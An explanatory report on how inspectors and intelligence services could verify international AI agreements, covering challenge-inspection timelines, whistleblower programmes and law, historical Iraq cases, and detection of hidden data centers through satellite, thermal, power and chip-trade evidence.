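# Inspecting Suspected AI Data Centers: How Fast Inspectors Get In and What Sends Them There

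## What are inspectors looking for, and why does the speed of entry matter?

Outside officials would inspect a suspected AI data center to find out whether its computers are training or running AI models in violation of a treaty or a country's own law. Officials already inspect chemical plants and firms that have bought controlled electronics, and until 2020 American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases. Such inspections barely exist for AI, so people who study them borrow from these older cases. They want to know what inspectors would have to find and how quickly they could get in, since the people inside may use any delay to hide the evidence.

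### Chips, clusters and data centers

Inspectors look first for *AI chips*, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Training means passing enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model for its users.

Makers usually mount eight H100s in one server. Hundreds of servers joined by very fast cabling form a *cluster*, which can work on a single training job. A *data center* is the building around the cluster, with its power supply, cooling and guards. Training jobs are becoming less tied to a single building, though. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Scher and Thiergart (2024)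 expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers function as one.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. They measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and a large run might get 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would do about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

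### What a limit on AI can be a limit on

The simplest rule to write is a limit on chips held. A state might promise to own no more than a set number of H100-equivalents, or to report every site above a certain size. *Undeclared compute* is any AI chip or data center that someone was required to report but didn't. *Restricted compute* is any AI chip that a given owner or place may not hold, or that nobody may use for a given purpose. Inspectors enforce a limit on chips by counting them, and the chips remain in their racks as evidence until someone removes them.

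Another option is to cap the FLOP of a single training run. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it does not forbid them. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a run as an only sometimes reliable proxy for danger, and they accept that a future agreement may have to look instead at inference, or at the further training a model gets after its main run. To check a cap on training runs, an inspector has to find out what the chips did in the past. The chips look the same after a forbidden run as before it, so the inspector has to rely on job logs, saved copies of the model and electricity readings. People can delete or forge most of these records.

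Rules can also govern use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, gives the example of a rule that every new frontier model must be tested for how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before its owners may deploy it at scale. Scher and Thiergart discuss a cruder rule that limits how chips are wired together. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links among themselves and very slow links to anything outside, with enough capacity to send answers to users but too little to take part in a big training run. Inspectors can at least see wiring, but where a rule concerns only the software on the chips, an operator can stop the forbidden job and start an innocent one in minutes.

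So three days of warning can be harmless under one rule and ruin an inspection under another, because it is little time to empty a large hall of servers but plenty to delete logs.

### Correct and complete

Whichever rule the parties choose, checking it involves two tasks, which Baker and colleagues distinguish. The first is to verify that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for months, are what their owners claim. The second is to verify that there are no *undeclared* uses. Nuclear inspectors have long called a declaration *correct* if it passes the first check and *complete* if it passes the second.

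Checking that a site's declaration is correct is largely bookkeeping. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Under a cap on training runs, the operator would also keep a register of what the chips did, and inspectors would try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The register accounts for 6.5 million, and the inspectors rerun a sample of the listed jobs and find them genuine. The missing 0.7 million chip-hours come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need. That gap is reassuring at one site, but much less so if ten sites have the same gap and someone could have linked the sites.

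Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors cannot count what they have not been shown. Baker and colleagues divide it into accounting for everything that known data centers do and making sure that no one has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. *Routine inspections*, which are scheduled visits to declared sites, mainly check correctness. To check completeness, inspectors use *challenge inspections*, which are visits to a particular site, declared or not, because someone suspects a violation there. The division is not perfectly clean, since a declared data center may run an undeclared job at night, and suspicion of that can also justify a challenge inspection.

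Scher and Thiergart are doubtful about searching for hidden buildings. They would rather track chips from the factory onward, since few companies make them and covert data centers may be hard to detect. They also worry that a cheating state would spread a run over many modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips in each, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small ones. Tracking chips is a good idea, but it can only reveal that some are missing. If sales records show 60,000 chips in a country and inspectors have counted 50,000, the missing 10,000 could be in one building or in twenty. Inspectors would still need someone to supply an address, and they would have to go there to check.

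People are especially important here because the technical alternatives are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, states could evade monitoring that relies on the chips or on devices attached to them. Scher and Thiergart think most of the mechanisms they review need years of development, whereas physical inspections could begin at once if governments let inspectors in.

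### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI agreement with inspection rights is known to be in force. Export-control officials do carry out *end-use checks*, in which they visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where, and used as, the buyer said. The most important talks between states are those between the United States and China, and they are a long way from inspections. Officials of the two countries held a first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington put the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The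 quoted passages do not mention inspections or limits on computing.

It is hard to tell what came of this. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had set their next meeting for 27 November, but it is uncertain whether they held it. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear.

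Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes for an international AI safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people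 know what form it would take, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

### From tip to entry: an invented case

There is no real AI inspection to follow, so this section uses an invented one. In this example, a group of states has agreed to declare every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and to carry out no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The *host state*, meaning the country where the suspected site is located, has secretly installed 10,000 H100s in a disused paper mill. It starts a training run there on 22 February 2027.

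| Stage | Dates in 2027 | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 8 March | – | A cooling engineer who worked at the mill writes to the inspectorate |
| Assessment | 8 to 22 March | 14 days | Analysts check who the engineer is and compare the story with satellite images |
| Decision to inspect | 22 to 26 March | 4 days | The member states' council argues, then votes for a challenge inspection |
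| Notice | 26 March, noon | 2 days until the team arrives | The inspectorate names the site to the host state, which must open it by noon on 29 March |
| Arrival | 28 March, noon | 1 day at the gate | The team reaches the mill and starts to watch what leaves |
| Entry | 29 March, noon | – | The inspectors go in |

The satellites in the assessment belong to one of the member states. Arms controllers call such means of watching another country from outside *national technical means*. While inspectors wait at the gate, they observe or search departing vehicles and people, which is called *exit monitoring*. When they enter, the host state may insist on *managed access*, which limits what they see to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. For instance, they might see the hall with the chips but not a room that holds a bank's servers.

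The *notice period* and the *access delay* are easy to confuse. The notice period runs from when the host state learns that a site will be inspected to the deadline for letting inspectors in. Here that is three days; arms-control treaties set notice periods of hours or days. The access delay runs from the first credible tip to entry, which here takes 21 days. Negotiators argue over the notice period because they can write it into a treaty, but in this case it makes up only one seventh of the access delay.

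The longer interval decides whether the inspectors arrive in time to stop the run. At 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, the mill needs 29 days to reach the limit, so it crosses the line on about 23 March, while the council is still arguing and before anyone has officially told the host state. Cutting the notice period to zero would not have helped. Cutting the assessment by a week would have got the inspectors in just in time, on 22 March, with the run about 97% of the way to the limit. The result depends heavily on the size of the site. With 100,000 chips, the run would have finished in under three days, before the engineer wrote. With 1,000, it would have taken more than nine months, and three weeks of procedure would have mattered little.

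The shorter interval matters more for concealment. The operators know from noon on 26 March that inspectors are coming, and nobody is monitoring the gate for the first two days. They can wipe records, load a harmless job and perhaps remove some of the chips. This assumes that the host state learned nothing before the official notice. If the engineer's employer grew suspicious or a council member talked, the hiding could have begun up to 18 days earlier, and a treaty clause that sets the notice period in hours would not prevent that.

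The table also leaves out the first two weeks of the run. The mill was already running on 22 February, but the access delay starts only on 8 March, when someone who knew about the mill first told the inspectorate.

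## How can whistleblowers reveal a hidden AI site?

The cooling engineer in the invented case was one of many people who could have written to the inspectorate, some of them months earlier. Electricians had to install a large power supply in the old paper mill, and somebody had to unload 1,250 servers. A state cannot build such a site without telling at least some of the people who build it. A *whistleblower* is an insider who deliberately reports a violation. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but nobody knows how often insiders would report a violation.

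### Who knows

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would know about an undeclared site. Construction workers, maintenance staff and guards know the building. Suppliers know about the chips, electricity and other equipment, and finance, procurement or legal staff handle the paperwork. Engineers set up the cluster, AI researchers use it, and officials order the project. The list is shorter when a state cheats inside a declared data center, because nobody has to build or supply anything new. The main witnesses are then the researchers, the officials and the staff who manage the cluster.

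Most of these people know only part of what happens at the site. A guard can tell that a building is important without knowing what runs in it, and an electrician may believe that the client is a bank. The researchers and engineers know the most. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate their number by counting the people whom companies credit in papers about their models. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. The companies named 85, 222 and 712 "core contributors", respectively.

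These counts are too low in that they leave out builders, guards and suppliers, and in GPT-4's case the Microsoft staff who provided the infrastructure. But they may be too high for a secret project, because all three were commercial projects with no reason to keep the team small, and a state with something to hide would involve as few people as it could. So 287 is a reasonable size for an open project, but a secret one could be smaller.

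Hiding a site can also create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater so that satellites cannot see it. Few companies have built underwater data centers, so the state might have to hire one that has, and that company's employees would know about the site. A site underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory would attract less notice, but it would still need more accomplices than a normal data center.

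### The odds that somebody talks

The usual argument for whistleblowers is that a secret shared by hundreds of people will not stay secret. A simple formula makes the argument precise. Let *n* be the number of insiders and *p* the chance that any one of them reports the site. Each insider then stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one person reports is

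1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 100 insiders and a *p* of 1%, that comes to 63%. With a *p* of 0.1% it is only about 10%.

| Number of insiders | Chance of a report if *p* is 1% | Chance of a report if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 287 (as for GPT-4) | 94% | 25% |
| 529 (as for Llama 3) | over 99% | 41% |
| 1,254 (as for Gemini) | over 99% | 71% |

No one has measured *p* for a secret AI project, and both columns are plausible. For a project the size of GPT-4, the chance ranges from one in four to near certainty, depending on *p*.

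The formula also leaves out time. If *p* is 1% *per year*, then 100 insiders give a 63% chance of a report within a year, but only about 8% within the 29 days that the paper mill needed to reach the limit. The choice of rule therefore matters, because insiders may have years to report a breach of a limit on chips held, but perhaps only a month to report a forbidden training run before it ends. Builders and suppliers are valuable partly because they know about a site long before its first job starts, but at that stage they can report a breach only if the rules forbid the site itself.

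A bigger problem is the assumption that insiders decide independently. At a secret site, the same security officers would vet everyone and turn away the people most likely to talk. If the state jails one leaker, everyone else hears about it. Colleagues who think the project protects their country probably sought each other out for that reason, and they keep each other convinced. Insiders' decisions are therefore correlated, which makes the average *p* misleading.

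Suppose there are ten secret sites with 100 insiders each. At nine of them, vetting and fear have worked so well that nobody would ever report. At the tenth, morale is terrible and each person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average *p* across all ten sites is still 1%, so the formula predicts that about six sites will be exposed, but only one will be. Doubling the staff everywhere would change nothing, because the nine silent sites would only gain more people who would never report. A large headcount is reassuring only if some insiders escape the vetting and fear, which is a good reason to pay attention to suppliers and builders who work for many clients.

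Automation could reduce the other number in the formula, the size of the team. Baker and colleagues note that AI systems increasingly do software engineering and AI research, so a future project may need far fewer people. With a *p* of 1%, shrinking a team from 287 people to 20 lowers the chance of a report from 94% to 18%. They expect some people to remain, such as leaders, construction and maintenance staff, and those who oversee the AI systems. They also suggest a possible rule requiring AI systems that do software engineering to be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that training, but doing so would add another person who knew about the project.

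Stricter rules can also lower *n*, because they apply to smaller sites that fewer people can build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It includes whistleblowers among several ways to find existing chips. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, which a few people could install in an afternoon. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a site with 10,000 chips than a basement with 24.

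### A programme that makes talking easier

Since the cheater mostly chooses *n*, a whistleblower programme has to change *p*. Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed design, which assumes that the inspected state has agreed to cooperate.

The state and the inspectors would first agree that employees may describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but may not hand over models, data or code. The state would then have to send relevant staff, at regular intervals, to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. The visits have to be in person because a government can film its employees and tamper with their computers, and ordinary encrypted messaging was not designed to protect people from that. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation would not identify a whistleblower.

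Inspectors would check that the visitors are who the state claims they are. They could look at publication records and social media, ask questions that only someone in that job could answer, and compare the number of visitors with the normal size of such a team. Sending impostors would be risky for the state, because any of them could reveal the trick.

Next, each employee would read the parts of the employer's declaration that concern his or her own work. This step is useful because even an employee who is unaware of any violation may know something that contradicts the declaration. For example, an engineer might read that a job used 1,000 chips when she remembers 4,000. The employee would read the declaration on an isolated computer while a state representative and an inspector guarded the room without being able to see the screen. The inspectors could take away a short digital fingerprint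 of the file to prove that the employee saw the same declaration that the state filed elsewhere.

Finally, the employee could report in confidence or say nothing. To encourage reporting, Baker and colleagues suggest adding money, asylum and a workplace culture that treats reporting as honourable. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets and pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help bring in. They estimate that such tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines in 2023. To discourage false claims, they would pay only after inspectors independently confirm a claim.

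The programme seems better suited to catching a false declaration than to finding a hidden site. The staff of a site that officially does not exist will not be on any list of visitors, so inspectors would have to hear about it from people with indirect knowledge of it, such as a supplier's employee or a researcher whose colleagues have disappeared to work on an unnamed project. Including everyone who might have such knowledge would be expensive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would therefore bring in only the most relevant employees and offer the rest anonymous online channels. They concede that a determined state might still find enough loyal people to defeat the whole arrangement.

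*Article X* of the draft treaty in MIRI's proposal, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about hidden chips, undeclared data centers, forbidden training or false declarations. It would also cover contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives and close associates who are in danger. Member states would have to prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and other retaliation, and any contract that forbids such a report would be void. The treaty's inspectorate would run confidential reporting channels with an option to stay anonymous. Member states would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and coordinate a safe route out.

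Asylum is probably the most important of these promises, because it is the only one that other countries can keep on their own. The ban on retaliation binds the host state, but at a secret government site the host state is also the party with a motive to retaliate. The draft also requires each member to set up a domestic reporting channel that connects to the inspectorate's, which is convenient in an honest country but would be foolish to use in one that is cheating. Asylum helps only people who can reach a border, and a secretive state may hold its staff's passports. The article mentions "incentives" for whistleblowers but doesn't set any reward.

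### Kamel and Curveball

The best-known success and the best-known failure of inside sources in weapons inspection both come from Iraq. The success involved Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes and helped to conceal them. United Nations inspectors had been working in Iraq since 1991, and by July 1995 their evidence about imported bacterial growth media had made Iraq admit that it had produced biological agents. Iraq still denied having put them into weapons.

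On 8 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government assumed he would tell everything, so it spoke first. It admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and on 20 August it led the inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq claimed that he had hidden them there without its knowledge. The inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman two days later. Most of the benefit therefore came less than two weeks after he fled, before he had told them anything.

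This is encouraging, but it fits the ten-sites example better than the simple formula. Thousands of people had worked on Iraq's weapons, and four years of inspections had not produced another source like Kamel. He revealed the secret after falling out with his relatives in the ruling family. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 on a promise of pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

He had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 war, which turned out to be largely true. American officials left that out when they cited his defection in 2002 and 2003 as evidence of what Iraq was hiding. So even a well-placed and mostly truthful source did not prevent a serious mistake.

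Whistleblowing failed in the case of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence officers called *Curveball*. He came to Germany in 1999, asked for asylum and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The Germans passed about a hundred reports to the United States but gave American officers almost no chance to question him. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

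Three days later, UN inspectors visited Djerf al-Nadaf, a site near Baghdad that Curveball had described. They found a wall where he had said the trucks drove in, and no trace of biological weapons. The invasion went ahead in March anyway. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

Curveball's tip was more than three years old when inspectors checked it, and they had to visit the site to do so. Fast access is therefore useful even when no one is cheating, because it clears innocent sites quickly, provided that governments believe the result.

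His case also shows a drawback of offering asylum, since he had something to gain from an interesting story. A government can hold back a cash reward until inspectors confirm a claim, but it can't reasonably leave someone in danger for that long. If one tip in twenty is true, and analysts accept 90% of the true tips and 10% of the false ones, they would accept nine true tips and nineteen false ones out of 200. About two thirds of the resulting inspections would find nothing. MIRI's draft caps challenge inspections at 20 per country per year, so false tips could use up much of the allowance.

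### How an inspection can expose the source

The host state learns from an inspection that somebody knew where to look. Its security service can then ask who knew about the site and which of those people had recently travelled, quarrelled with a manager or made an unusual call. In the invented case, the official notice came 18 days after the engineer's letter, so investigators would not know which day mattered and would have to examine all 18. If the notice had come a day after the letter, they could have started with the previous day.

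What the inspectors do inside can narrow the list of suspects further. Suppose 100 people knew about the mill, but the inspectors walk straight to an unmarked pump room that only five engineers have ever entered. The list then shrinks from 100 people to five. The risk of being identified is greatest at small, tightly held sites, where insiders are also the least likely to report.

The inspectorate can protect its source in several ways. It can move the engineer and her family abroad before it acts, although her disappearance may alert the host. It can wait for a second source, such as satellite images, that would explain the visit without her. It can include the mill in a batch of inspections, or search the whole site in a fixed order and reach the pump room late. Searching in a fixed order adds only hours, but the other measures may add days or weeks to the access delay.

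Regular meetings with all staff, as in the programme of Baker and colleagues, would hide the source better than anything done afterwards, because everyone would have spoken to inspectors. But if the meetings were monthly, an employee who noticed a violation on a random day would wait about 15 days on average for the next one, and the mill's forbidden run took only 29 days.

MIRI's draft treaty limits who may learn a whistleblower's name and treats unauthorised disclosure as a violation. But the evidence itself could also identify her. An Executive Council would consider the evidence before deciding on each challenge inspection, and Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be its first members, so a representative of the suspected state could be present. Even a description such as "a cooling engineer" would be nearly enough to find her. Presenting only a vague summary would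 protect her but make her account harder to check, and Curveball's story survived for years partly because few people could examine its source.

Carelessness here does lasting harm. If the host state arrests the engineer, everyone at its other secret sites learns that writing to the inspectorate can lead to arrest, and *p* falls for all of them.

### What the law offers today

No current law specifically rewards people for reporting a hidden AI site. The closest proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, concerns smuggled chips. It would pay people who report violations of US export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces them. The Senate passed an amended version on 20 May 2026, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, but there is no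 known vote by the full House.

The measure will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lawmakers could still attach it to the annual defence bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named three other chip bills in the Senate's version and not this one.

The bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to successful enforcement. The Bureau would have 120 days to open a secure website for tips. It would have to begin a formal investigation of any credible tip within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for a lawful report. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House bill, adds that foreigners would qualify for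 payment and that the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

Supporters of whistleblower rewards have a good precedent in the SEC's scheme, which has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The sums could be large here too. Several reported smuggling cases in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and a $100 million fine would bring the informant at least $10 million. Lawfare also describes a case in which the analysis firm TechInsights alerted TSMC to a violation and TSMC told the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China by then. An insider with an incentive to report the violation might have come forward sooner.

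The bill has two limits as a way to find hidden sites. Its rewards come out of fines, and the United States cannot collect a fine from a foreign government's secret data center, so it would mainly attract people who know about the exporter or the middleman, which may yield a delivery address. The bill also allows 60 days to open an investigation, which is acceptable when the goal is a penalty but is almost three times the whole access delay at the paper mill. Some informants already have other routes. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over tariff evasion and contract fraud, and a Justice Department pilot programme that accepts reports of export violations.

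US law does less for employees who only want to keep their jobs. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers they feared were legal. A treaty would partly solve this problem for hidden sites if member states wrote its limits into their own law, because an undeclared data center would then be illegal.

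The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close some of the gap. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, after Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, but it offers no reward. Its focus on AI companies could also leave out useful witnesses to a hidden site, such as a security firm's guard or a builder's electrician. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks at large AI developers.

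The European Union has gone further in giving whistleblowers a place to report. In November 2025 its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, opened an online tool through which people who work with model developers can report suspected breaches anonymously and in any official EU language. The EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. An engineer could use the tool to report that a developer had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP for the European market and had failed to notify the authorities as the Act requires. A guard who found a hall full of unexplained AI chips would have less to report, since the Act does not require anyone to declare chips.

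## How does intelligence pick out a site to inspect?

If the cooling engineer had said nothing, somebody would have had to notice the paper mill from outside. An AI data center takes up land, draws power, gives off heat and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so people abroad can look for traces of it. Some traces appear more than a year before the first training job, and others only once it is running. Most have an innocent explanation on their own, so choosing a site to inspect largely means combining weak clues.

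### Watching a data center go up

Satellite images are the best-developed method. The research organisation Epoch AI uses them to keep a public database of AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In sharp images, analysts can also count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

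Construction reveals a large new data center long before it starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was structurally complete by February 2025. Epoch judged it operational that June, 20 months after clearing began, partly because the cooling fans had left coloured streaks in an image, a sign that they were turning. Even the largest sites take up to two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If inspectors had started asking questions when land clearing began, a three-week delay in access would matter little.

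But Horinger was never a secret, and its construction began with an official ceremony. Epoch finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, and only then examines the images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized Amazon's style of building. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch probably just hasn't listed much of the rest, since the database consists mostly of American sites. Still, 46% is a modest share given that most owners are not hiding their sites.

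The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who contributed to Epoch's project, casts doubt on whether images can find unknown data centers. They are much better for checking a claim about a known place. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, a photograph taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had sought permits for 15. Images can therefore help inspectors check what a declaration says about a site, but they are less useful for finding sites it leaves out.

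Smaller data centers are harder to identify. The Federation of American Scientists study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings, and Epoch says it misses many below 100 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents need about 1 MW. At that ratio, a 50 MW site could hold 50,000 of them and finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. The paper mill would need only about 10 MW. It already had walls, a roof and a road, so satellite images would show at most some new cooling units.

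Even a visible data center may not reveal much about its contents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists four roofed buildings in Texas that Epoch could not yet confirm were operational. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

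A state can also build where satellite images show little. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be hard to use images and open sources to detect data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, or training that developers spread over many small clusters. They therefore treat both methods as supplements to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. An underground site is hard to see once it is finished, but digging it takes time, and Scher and Thiergart point out that agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Less is known about underwater sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) begins by noting that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they are, or knew whether they could be built at the scale of frontier training.

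### Heat and electricity

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which satellites can detect with infrared cameras. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging especially promising for concealed sites because the heat is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes between day and night, since the chips and cooling run constantly.

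Thermal satellite images are improving. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reported the company's claim that the image showed which substations and cooling systems were under load. SatVu launched another satellite in March 2026. Heat indicates that machines are working, but it may not distinguish a bitcoin mine, like the one at Rockdale, from a training cluster.

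Heat is also a late sign. The paper mill would have become warm only when the chips started, 29 days before the forbidden run reached its limit. Paper mills often stand beside rivers, and the operators could have hidden much of the heat by pumping it into a large body of water, which Wasil and colleagues list as an evasion technique.

Electricity records can reveal a site earlier, because a developer usually has to request a grid connection before anyone installs the chips. Once the site is running, its electricity use also gives a rough measure of how much computing it does. At 10 MW, the mill would use about 7 million kilowatt-hours in 29 days, far more than expected for a building that is supposed to be empty.

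The host state could have avoided this by choosing a paper mill that was still operating. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no distinctive power signature at the scale of 1,000 H100-equivalents, where large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores also draw a steady load. A state can also stay off the grid by generating power on site or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, put the chips inside a power plant. Outsiders might have to steal the power records, because a power company in the host state is unlikely to help foreign inspectors against its own government.

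Even honest states have reason to refuse. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, warns that power data combined with satellite images, hiring and publications could expose a laboratory's schedule for developing models.

### Following the chips and the money

Before a secret site can run, someone has to buy the chips. Epoch estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so a 10 MW site would cost roughly $380 million, about two thirds of it for computers and networking. Purchases this large may show up in customs, bank or company records months before the chips are switched on.

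Customs records can help show that chips have been diverted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling, but it published the finding in September 2026, at least eight months after the last of those shipments. Figures published sooner are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion a year later, but the computers could have been for smugglers or for Malaysia's own data centers.

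Such totals don't show where the chips are, either. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough for 66 sites like the paper mill, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made separate estimates from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and of resale inside China, and the two overlapped substantially. The think tank CNAS (2025) looked at sellers and found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A state that makes its own chips, or uses older ones, can avoid leaving customs records.

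Purchase records can be more specific because they can name a buyer, which gives inspectors somewhere to start. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. But 56 chips fill only seven servers, and a secret government project is unlikely to publish its purchases.

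Data centers also need specialised cooling, power and networking equipment, so Baker and colleagues suggest using the suppliers' public statements and private records to find sites. An order for chillers might reveal a site long before it produces any heat. But the buyer can give a false destination or use domestic suppliers whose records foreigners never see.

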